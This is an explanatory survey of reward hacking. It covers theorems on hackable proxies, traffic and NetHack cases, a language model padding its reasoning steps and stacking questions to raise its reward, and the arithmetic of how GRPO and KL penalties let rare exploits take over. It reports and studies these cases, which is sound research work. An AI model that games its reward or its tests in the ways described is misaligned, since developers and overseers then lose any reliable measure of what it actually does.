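Osei deliberately built a gap between the proxy and the true reward. Skalse and colleagues worked out when a designer could avoid such a gap. They proved that an unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two is constant. This holds for the set of all policies and for any smaller set that contains an open set, meaning at least one policy along with every small change to its action probabilities. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of them reachable, finitely many actions, at least two, and rewards that depend only on what happens at the current step.

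The proof relies on visit counts. For each state and action, a policy's visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

Each policy is thus a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward rises steadily in one direction across that space. Suppose the space is a flat map, where the proxy rises towards the north and the true reward towards the north-east. From any point with room to move in every direction, a step west-north-west raises the proxy slightly and lowers the true reward. Such a step can be ruled out only if both rewards rise in the same direction, and then they rank every pair of policies the same way.

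When a policy chooses actions at random, its action probabilities can shift by any small amount. This is why the proxy for the cleaning robot's attic and bedroom became hackable once the robot was allowed to clean a room only some of the time.

Skalse and colleagues show that a designer can't avoid this problem by ignoring bad policies on the grounds that a good training algorithm won't settle on them. The policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best still include an open set, however small that distance is. So do the policies that almost always take the same action in each state but occasionally explore.

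Useful proxies are possible when the set of policies is finite, because there are gaps between the policies. If we gradually change the true reward, we eventually reverse the order of some pair of policies. Just before that happens, the changed reward ties two policies that the true reward ranks differently, without reversing the order of any pair. This tie is harmless because choosing between the two policies can't raise the proxy.

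*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows, however, that this guarantee fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. Any two non-constant rewards then rank the policies either in the same order or in exactly the reverse order. The paper also covers agents trained with a correct reward in an inaccurate simulator. If the set of policies is large enough, it is again nearly unavoidable that the simulator ranks some pair of them in the wrong order, and for finite sets there is no general guarantee like the one for rewards. The twitching swimmers and box surfers would therefore be hard to rule out by perfecting the reward alone.

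It is less clear how far the theorem applies to real networks. A neural network with fewer weights than there are pairs of states and actions can represent only a lower-dimensional subset of all possible policies, which contains no open set. A language model is an extreme case, since its states include every text it could read or write. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets without open subsets, only one of which allows a useful proxy. The theorem alone therefore can't show that a particular language model's reward is hackable, but it also gives no reason to think that the reward is safe.

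### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Because almost no practical proxy can be unhackable in this sense, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan took a different approach in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from how designers choose proxies. A designer imagines some typical behaviour and picks a measure that tracks the objective under it. The base policy in their definition represents this behaviour. A proxy is acceptable if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. It is hackable if a policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does:

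$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

This definition allows a proxy to be badly wrong about situations the base policy never reaches. It also sets a threshold, so a policy with a mediocre result doesn't count as a hack merely because a better one exists.

Their traffic simulation shows how a sensible proxy can fail. A few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers, and the designer wants to cut total commuting time. The proxy is average speed, because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes when people drive normally. Trained on this proxy, the autonomous cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so that traffic already on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind them couldn't join it. Total commuting time, as the true reward measures it, was about 25 times worse than under the base policy. The correlation between speed and commuting time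 came from normal driving, in which people almost never park on an on-ramp.

Laidlaw and colleagues also found that training on the proxy reward without any restraint produced a policy that earned less true reward than the base policy. This happened in all five of their test environments, including one in which they fine-tuned a language model on a learned reward.

They also prove that staying close to the base policy limits the damage. Let $\Delta J$ be the change in return compared with the base policy, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of each reward under that policy. Then

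$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

$\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. The bound holds only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does. Suppose $\rho = 0.8$ and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward could fall.

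The bound, like the definition, is more useful for a language model than for an agent that starts from random weights. A racing score may correlate with progress while a boat drifts at random near the start, but that correlation is weak evidence of what will happen once the boat can steer.

Even for language models, the usual penalty may protect less as tasks get longer. It compares the probabilities of actions, whereas the bound depends on the situations those actions lead to. The two are equivalent when a model writes a single answer, but in a long task, small changes in action can add up. In another of the simulations, a policy that gave diabetic patients only slightly less insulin than the base policy left their glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and situations to matter for language models that hold long conversations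 or use tools.

None of these results proves that training will reach an exploit, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Two misranked policies could differ by a tiny amount, or be so strange that no training run would find them. In the invented race, the loop does no harm if the boat never goes near the buoys. The definition that Skalse and colleagues use even counts policies that earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward. Their example, an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, is no cause for concern. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* concerns policies that are optimal for the proxy, and real training often stops short of those.

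### A broader reward in NetHack

One obvious remedy for a narrow score is a reward that covers more of what people care about. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Motif* with NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. They took their reward from a language model, but the agent itself contained no language model and began with no knowledge of the game.

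NetHack displays short messages such as "The door opens." The researchers asked Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, to choose between pairs of these messages. They turned these preferences into a reward, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in an episode, so that an agent would get less reward from simple loops.

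An agent trained only on the broader reward, Llama 2's preferences, achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It also lived longer, killed more monsters and was less likely to kill its own pet. The agent trained on the score rushed down into the dungeon, where the monsters were too strong for it.

In another task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The environment paid 50 points for reaching the oracle and nothing for anything else. With this reward and Llama 2's preferences combined, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games. When the researchers watched it play, however, they found that it almost never left the first level:

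- It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten.
- It killed the mold and ate the corpse.
- It then approached another monster without attacking. Hallucination changes how monsters appear, and sooner or later this one looked like the oracle.

The environment checked only whether a nearby character looked like the oracle, so it declared the task complete.

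An agent trained on the task reward alone didn't find this trick. Klissarov and colleagues therefore call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two separately harmless rewards produced bad behaviour together. But the task reward's check for the oracle was already faulty. That agent also failed to find the real oracle, so missing the trick doesn't show that the check was safe. Llama 2's preferences seem to have helped by teaching the agent trained on both rewards to survive long enough to exploit the faulty check.

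The outcome also depended on the wording of the prompt to Llama 2. When the researchers reworded it without really changing its meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. When they counted only successes without hallucination, the agent still learned the task, but succeeded less often.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that Motif's reward lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. That guarantee wouldn't have removed the exploit in the oracle task, because it preserves the ranking of policies under the task reward, which was as high for a hallucinated oracle as for a real one. Motif is a single experiment in one game, but it shows that a broad reward can make an agent more capable without fixing a narrow check elsewhere in the objective.

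### How narrow are the graders of language models?

Language models get their rewards from graders instead of game scores. The common types differ in what they measure:

| Grader | What earns reward | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | A final answer that matches the reference | Faulty reasoning or a lucky guess |
| Unit tests | The right output on chosen inputs | Errors on all other inputs |
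| Rubric | Each listed criterion that a judge considers met | Faults that nobody listed |
| Preference reward model | Text like that which raters preferred | Mistakes that raters overlooked, or unfamiliar text |
| Process reward model | Each step of reasoning that looks correct | Whether the step was necessary |

Training with a process reward model can produce almost exactly the same loop as the boat's. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1. In one version, the language model also received the sum of the scores that a process reward model gave to each step.

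The trained model wrote far more steps, many of them useless. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it produced steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which each scored above 0.9. It then continued with single words and emoji, which scored much lower but still above zero. The return for this one solution reached 146.42. As in the boat race, repeated small rewards added up to more than a single large one. The model ended up less accurate than one trained only on correct answers.

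Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. One subtracts a threshold from every step's score and caps the result at zero, so a step can lower the total reward but never raise it. The other rewards the differences between neighbouring steps' scores, which largely cancel when added up, as potential-based bonuses do. Both made training more stable. Potential-based shaping also carries over to systems built on language models. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a policy to control the software around a fixed language model, proves that shaping changes the expected return by the same amount for every policy, provided the potential is zero at the end. Its experiments, however, set every potential to zero and reward only the final result.

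Other fixes have replaced one exploit with another. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes judging a solution by its weakest step, so that adding good steps can't raise the score. With one choice of baseline, training favoured solutions with fewer steps, and the model learned to put everything into a single step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to check. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes more generally that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

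*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar sequence in a model that learned to write critiques. The first reward measured how many of the points in a human critique also appeared in the model's critique. The model wrote far too many points, and its benchmark results got worse. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised unnecessary points, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques. They then told the judge to check for repetition. A rubric that rewards each criterion met without penalising padding would probably have the same weakness as the first reward.

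Partial credit can reward unintended behaviour even when the grader has the correct answer. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the reward for one calculus problem is 1.0 for the correct answer, 117, and 0.6 for 118, a known near miss. Other answers earn credit for their reasoning. The paper describes models "farming" this credit by repeating early steps, and its reward function subtracts 0.3 from any looping solution that never reaches the correct answer.

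A checker that grades only the final answer avoids this weakness because it gives a reward at most once per attempt, so the model can't increase its reward by repeating itself. It also matches the intended objective more closely than the CoastRunners score did, since someone who asks for the tenth term of a sequence mostly wants the right number. For this kind of task, a language model's reward can be harder to exploit than a game score, even though it measures only one thing.

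Unit tests fall in between. A program that passes a thorough set of tests usually does its job, but the tests cover only some inputs, and a program can pass by handling those inputs as special cases. The test that GenProg passed with an empty list would be just as narrow for a program written by a language model.

Preference reward models are not safe to optimise, even though they are broader than any game score and reflect tone, accuracy, clarity and anything else that influenced the raters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that models trained on such rewards learned to ask several questions in one reply and to present questions as lists of options. The same behaviours appeared when the models conducted whole conversations, even though the reward was the average score of the replies, so a longer conversation didn't automatically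 earn more.

A language model also trains on many prompts, while the CoastRunners agent played one game, so an exploit that works on just one prompt earns only a small part of the total reward. But developers often use one preference model to score the responses to all of these prompts, and an exploit such as stacking questions can earn extra reward on many of them.

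## Search: how training finds an exploit and makes it a habit

A high-scoring exploit becomes a habit only if the agent tries it at least once and training then makes it more likely over many updates.

### One policy-gradient step

In the invented boat race, at a discount factor of 0.99, finishing was worth about 13 points and circling the buoys about 28. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the boat makes a single choice at the start of each episode. Its policy has one weight for racing and one for circling, and at the moment it races 90% of the time. A training step goes as follows:

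1. The boat plays ten episodes. It races in nine and circles in one.
2. The training program compares each episode with a baseline, the policy's average return, which is 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 28 = 14.5. The circling episode is 13.5 above the baseline and each racing episode is 1.5 below it. This difference is the episode's advantage.
3. The program raises the weight of circling and lowers the weight of racing. With a step size of 0.01, the probability of circling rises from 10% to about 12.7%.

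If later batches also match the policy's current probabilities, circling passes 50% after five steps and 90% after nine.

The designer's intent doesn't enter the calculation, so the update would be exactly the same if circling were what the designer wanted.

The early stages are much slower. A boat that circled in only 1% of episodes would need more than thirty steps to reach 10%. For a simple policy like this one, the average change in the weight of choice $i$, per episode, is

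$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,(R_i - \bar R),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of the choice, $R_i$ its return and $\bar R$ the policy's average return. Because of the factor $\pi_i$, a rare exploit grows slowly at first and then takes over quickly.

When an exploit and an honest solution both earn full marks, training usually favors the one the policy already finds more often. If a policy solves a task honestly in 30% of attempts and exploits it in 0.1%, training strengthens the honest solution 300 times as fast. An exploit has a better chance of becoming a habit if it scores higher than the honest solution or if the policy hardly ever solves the task honestly.

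### GRPO and the rare success

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization that needs less computation because it doesn't train a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group, so developers often run it with far more samples per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

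Dividing by the group's standard deviation favours rare successes. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the effect for rewards of 0 and 1. If a fraction $p$ of the answers pass, each passing answer gets the advantage

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

When half of the answers in a group pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1. When only one of 64 passes, its advantage is about 7.9, whereas subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation would give 0.98. If all the answers pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

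Suppose a programming problem is too hard for the model, and 63 of its 64 answers fail. If the remaining answer passes because its code detects the test inputs, it gets the full weight of 7.9. GRPO limits how far a single update can usefully raise a token's probability. This slows the learning of the exploit, but the limit applies equally to honest answers.

Mroueh also proves that a model trained using GRPO with a KL penalty ends up with a higher probability of success (a reward of 1) than the reference model, provided the reference model's probability was above zero. This increase is desirable if the grader is sound, but the theorem applies equally to a model that passes by cheating.

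### Finding the exploit

Suppose each rollout contains a certain exploit with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that it appears at least once in $N$ rollouts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

For an exploit with $p = 0.00001$, 100,000 rollouts give a probability of about 63%. With 300,000 rollouts it rises to about 95%.

Training runs can easily be this large. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions, so one pass through them with 64 answers each would produce about 9.2 million rollouts. An exploit that worked on every question and appeared in one answer in a million would turn up about nine times. If it worked on only one question, the model would have 64 chances to find it, and about a 0.006% probability of doing so. A loophole in a grader that scores every question is therefore much easier to find than a mistake in a single answer key.

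In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that more rollouts per prompt can make hacking start earlier, although a model's initial rate of hacking did not by itself determine when hacking took over.

The formula has a fixed $p$, but training changes it, so an agent that starts with almost no chance of finding an exploit can still find it later. The hide-and-seek agents of Baker and colleagues had practically no chance of surfing on a box in their first games, because they couldn't yet move boxes or climb ramps. They learned both skills by competing, and surfing then needed only a few more steps.

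The starting policy determines which exploits an agent is likely to find at first. Suppose a game has six buttons and an untrained network presses them roughly at random. It produces any given sequence of three presses about once in 216 tries, but any given sequence of twenty only about once in 3.7 quadrillion. So it tries many short, odd behaviours, such as moving back and forth over a target, but hardly ever carries out a long plan.

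Unlike an agent that starts with random weights, a pretrained language model can write a long program that works on the first attempt. It can just as easily write one that looks up the expected answers, because its training text contained plenty of code that handles special cases. A network with random weights, choosing evenly among 50,000 tokens, would write any particular ten-token line about once in $10^{47}$ attempts. But the pretrained model would rarely do anything as aimless as the hopping that made the platforms blink in Q\*bert.

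### Keeping the exploit under a KL penalty

A KL penalty can stop an exploit from taking over, but only if it is large enough. With the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $y$ is a complete output, $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the policy's own outputs, and it is zero only if the two models are identical.

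Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximises this:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big).$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rewrites the objective as $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole sequences of states, so the result also covers agents that act over many steps.

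This formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. At $\beta = 0.05$, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the optimal policy uses the exploit with odds of about 485 to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is only about 22,000, and the exploit's probability reaches only about 2%. The exploit and everything else are equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.072.

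The more often the reference model already uses an exploit, the harder the exploit is to suppress. The table gives the exploit's share of the optimal policy's outputs.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Exploit starts at 1 in a million | Exploit starts at 1 in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 13% |

If pretraining has made a certain way of cheating familiar, a penalty that would have contained a more obscure exploit may not be enough.

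Common training practices weaken the penalty further. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which makes the reward gap between passing and failing at least 2 under Mroueh's formula. If the exploit were the only way to pass, $\beta = 0.1$ would no longer limit its probability to 2%, and the odds would be at least 485 to 1 in favor of the exploit. *DeepSeekMath* used an even smaller coefficient, 0.04.

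*DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version of GRPO that replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round. In the simpler calculation, without GRPO's scaling, an exploit that reached 2% in the first round at $\beta = 0.1$ would start the second round from there and end it with odds of 485 to 1 in its favor. The iterative version also keeps training the reward model on new samples, which might close the loophole in the meantime.

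Some developers leave the penalty out, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does when training a model to solve math problems with tools. Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimal policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, however unlikely that output was at the start. They see this as a problem even when the reward is perfect, because the model's outputs lose their variety.

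Mroueh notes that developers consider checkable rewards less prone to hacking than learned reward models, but cites earlier work in which models hacked even checkable rewards when the KL penalty was small.

### Why an exploit that never appears is not learned

A training run learns only from the outputs it samples, although the formula for the optimum covers every possible output. If an exploit has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each rollout, a run of a million rollouts has only about a 0.1% chance of producing it. If it doesn't appear, its reward never enters an update and the model doesn't learn it, even if the optimal policy would use it all the time.

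In one experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) approximates the optimum directly instead of training a policy. It samples 8,192 responses to each prompt from a reference model and reweights them by $\exp(R/\beta)$. A response missing from the sample gets no weight, whatever its reward. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would be missing from more than 99% of such samples.

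An exploit's own reward can't reinforce it until the model samples it. But a neural network's outputs share weights, so an update that reinforces a mild shortcut can also make similar but more extreme ones more likely before the model has ever tried them. The probability of an exploit can therefore rise until the model samples it.

### More capable agents, and sudden changes

Both discovery and retention suggest that a stronger search should lead to more gaming. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this with nine flawed proxies in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents in four environments: a traffic simulator, a model of COVID-19 policy, a simulation of blood glucose control for diabetic patients and the Atari game Riverraid.

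Their proxies had three kinds of flaw, which they illustrate with traffic:

- The proxy can give the right goals the wrong weights, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little.
- It can measure a goal in a different way, for example by average speed instead of commuting time.
- It can cover too small an area, for example by measuring speed on the highway but not on local streets.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" tests agents made more capable by larger networks, finer control over actions, more accurate observations or longer training. The more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker ones.

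Sometimes the change was abrupt, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic experiment, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway full of simulated human drivers. As in the traffic simulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. Agents with small networks merged, but above a certain network size, the agent stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute.

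This is a problem for anyone who tests a reward on small agents first. The small agents merged properly, and nothing in their results indicated that larger ones would stop. The earlier arithmetic suggests how something similar could happen during a single run, since an exploit can stay rare for many updates and then spread within a few. This is only an analogy, though, because Pan and colleagues found the shift by comparing networks of different sizes.

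### Over-optimisation in language models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the classic experiment on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They had it choose between pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

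The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on factors such as the size of the proxy model. On this curve, the whole gain has disappeared by the time $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

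Gao and colleagues also consider random error in the proxy, but simple noise can't fully explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation partly selects outputs whose noise happens to be high. When the noise and the gold score have equal variances, the gold score rises by only half as much as the proxy. But it would still never fall as the proxy rose. The proxies probably also had systematic errors, which the policy could exploit.

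Policy size mattered much less than in Pan and colleagues' study. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares the two studies and adds a case in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

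The two studies are compatible. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, both pretrained, and averaged over a broad range of prompts, so a sudden change on a few prompts would hardly show. Pan and colleagues varied the size of networks that each had a single task to learn. A larger network might be able to carry out an exploit that a smaller one couldn't, whereas both of Gao and colleagues' language models could already write fluent answers. Neither study alone shows that scale always makes gaming worse or that it never does.

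Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that nearly the same curve fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that the benefit shrinks with each round.

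Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no more real gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Taken literally, doubling a gain that is limited by data would require going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

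Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as predicted, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well in several tests. They selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, so their result is about how much optimization a proxy can support and doesn't show what a reinforcement learning run will find.

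### Does a blank start make gaming more likely?

Training from scratch favours gaming when the exploit is short and the intended task is long. In a boat-racing game, an untrained agent will hit a nearby buoy thousands of times before it completes a lap by chance, so training reinforces circling long before it can reinforce racing. A pretrained policy may already produce the intended solution often, and if the exploit scores no higher, the intended solution has the advantage from the first update.

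That advantage disappears on tasks the pretrained model can't do. If the model never solves a problem but can fool the tests, the exploit is the only success in its group of sampled attempts, and GRPO gives it a very large weight. Pretraining can also enable a model to find elaborate exploits that an untrained agent would never find by chance.

Starting out competent can even narrow the search. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, pretrained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters trained with GRPO on a small text version of the boat race. They settled at once into stepping on and off a single rewarded square, and the researchers report that they never sampled a policy that completed laps. Before this training, the models had scored poorly, but without the same gap between reward and intended objective. The researchers attribute the failure to the models' competence, since a model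 that can read the grid and head for the nearest reward rarely tries anything else.

The usual remedy for narrow exploration is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varying its choices. A small bonus made no difference in the boat race, and one ten times larger made the models' output incoherent. The bonus encourages variety in single tokens, whereas completing a lap requires following a different plan for many steps. But each group contained only four rollouts, so larger groups might have included a completed lap.

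None of these experiments compares an untrained and a pretrained policy on the same flawed reward, in the same environment and with the same number of rollouts, so we can't tell from them which would game more often overall. They do make it implausible that an agent has to start untrained to game its reward. Starting untrained most clearly affects which exploits the agent tries first, and it makes gaming more likely only when those exploits are easier to reach than the intended behaviour.

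## Game agents that start with prior training but no persona

The racing boat and most of the other classic agents lacked both prior training and a persona, so we can't tell from their behaviour which absence mattered. Some game agents did have prior training, either on human play or on a safer version of their task, but they never trained on text and had no character to simulate. If such an agent games its reward, neither a lack of prior training nor a bad character is needed to explain it.

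### Exploits beyond the reach of random play

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores chambers, collects keys and diamonds, and avoids traps. Random button presses earn a reward only about once in half a million steps, so an untrained agent has almost nothing to learn from. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) overcame this problem with one recording of human play, which scored 71,500 points. They made the recording with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes.

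The agent never learned to imitate the recording, which only determined where each practice game began:

1. At first, games started near the end of the recording, where the next reward was only a few moves away.
2. The agent learned from the game score, using Proximal Policy Optimization.
3. Once at least 20% of its games matched or beat the recording's score from that point on, the starting point moved back a little.
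4. This continued until the agent was playing from the very beginning.

Salimans and Chen explain the benefit with a toy problem, a walk along a cliff where one of two actions at each step is fatal and only the far end gives a reward. An agent that always starts at the beginning needs on the order of $2^N$ random steps to cross $N$ positions, or about a million for 20 positions. If its starting point moves back from the end toward the beginning, the number of steps grows only as $N^2$.

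The trained agent scored 74,500. It mostly followed the recorded route but collected more diamonds. Nearly nine minutes into the game, it also used a key that had reappeared, which let it continue in a way the recording didn't show. OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), the notes that accompany the code, describes this as exploiting "a flaw in the emulator". The later paper by Salimans and Chen instead calls it a feature of the game that they hadn't known about. Whether the agent found an exploit or just played well, as AlphaGo did with Move 37, depends on which description is right.

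Either way, the recording made the discovery much more likely, because random play would rarely get that far. However, Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* reports even higher scores without human demonstrations.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* and its successors train agents directly on recorded human actions. One successor, *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), provides a clearer case of an exploit. Its agents, which learned partly from demonstrations, beat the human baseline on four of eight tasks. On one of those four, they did so by exploiting a bug in the environment, a strategy that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

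### Demonstrations with a learned reward

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. Each agent first learned to imitate an expert's recorded play. It then learned from a reward model trained on comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds, while an extra training term continued to favour the expert's actions. In most runs, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons in place of a person.

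The demonstrations helped a lot in games that require long exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents made no progress from the comparisons alone. But good demonstrations didn't stop agents from following a flawed reward. In Seaquest, the expert averaged about 74,000 points, while agents that had learned from the expert's games scored about 500. They never learned to bring their submarine to the surface. The penalty for ending a game was small, and an agent could more than make up for it by staying underwater and shooting enemies for longer.

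Human feedback introduced other flaws. In Pong and Breakout, the people comparing clips cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the game's score doesn't penalise death, but they marked down clips in which the player died, and the agent became passive.

Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes in the frozen models, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their true score collapsed. When the reward model kept learning alongside the agent, the annotator could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common, and drops in the true score were only temporary.

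Ibarz and colleagues report persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback. They trained the frozen-feedback agents from scratch, so feedback might not have been the only difference. But even agents without demonstrations didn't hack persistently under live feedback, which suggests that continued corrections mattered more than the prior. The Seaquest and Pong cases show that corrections don't help when the feedback itself favours the wrong behaviour.

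### Pretraining without the exploit

A designer can also train an agent on its task before it encounters the exploit. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) combines this kind of pretraining with a test that screens new experience.

In the Box Moving task, the agent is supposed to push a box up a small grid by stepping on arrows. In the full version, a cell at the bottom gives a spurious bonus of 5 points, and the most rewarding policy triggers it repeatedly while moving the box down. In a safe version without the bonus, the agent learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function, which estimates the return that will follow.

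In the full version, the agent stores its experience and learns from random samples of it. Each new piece of experience is a transition, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the transition goes straight into storage. Otherwise, the program runs a test:

1. It makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, by default 5,000 in the grid tasks. One copy trains with the new transition and the other without it.
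2. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states.
3. It scores each run of $n$ steps with the agent's current estimates, where $\hat r_t$ is the reward model's prediction for step $t$ and $\hat q$ is the value function's estimate of the return still to come after the run:

$$\text{score} = \hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\,\hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n\,\hat q.$$

4. It keeps the transition if the copy that trained with it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

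In Box Moving, the copy that trains on the bonus learns to pursue it. The current reward model does not account for the bonus, so it gives that policy a low score, and the transition never enters the agent's training data.

The two copies must be trained for a long time because one update barely changes a policy. Opryshko and colleagues tried comparing policies before and after single updates, but this didn't reliably prevent hacking. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, its value estimates were already higher for the exploit.

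They also prove that if every score is within $\epsilon$ of the true return, the test rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, since the errors in two scores add up to at most $2\epsilon$. The size of $\epsilon$ depends on what the agent learned earlier.

Opryshko and colleagues used four grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In the robot tasks, random movement almost never triggered the exploit, so data from random behaviour replaced the safe version. Several comparisons help to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the test:

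| Agent | Exploit-free pretraining | Safeguard afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Yes | None | Gamed its reward |
| Full method, no pretraining | No | Test | Same as the ordinary learner in Box Moving |
| Frozen reward model | Yes | Pretrained reward model replaces the observed reward | Matched an agent trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks |
| Full method | Yes | Test | Comparable to an agent trained on the true reward in all seven |

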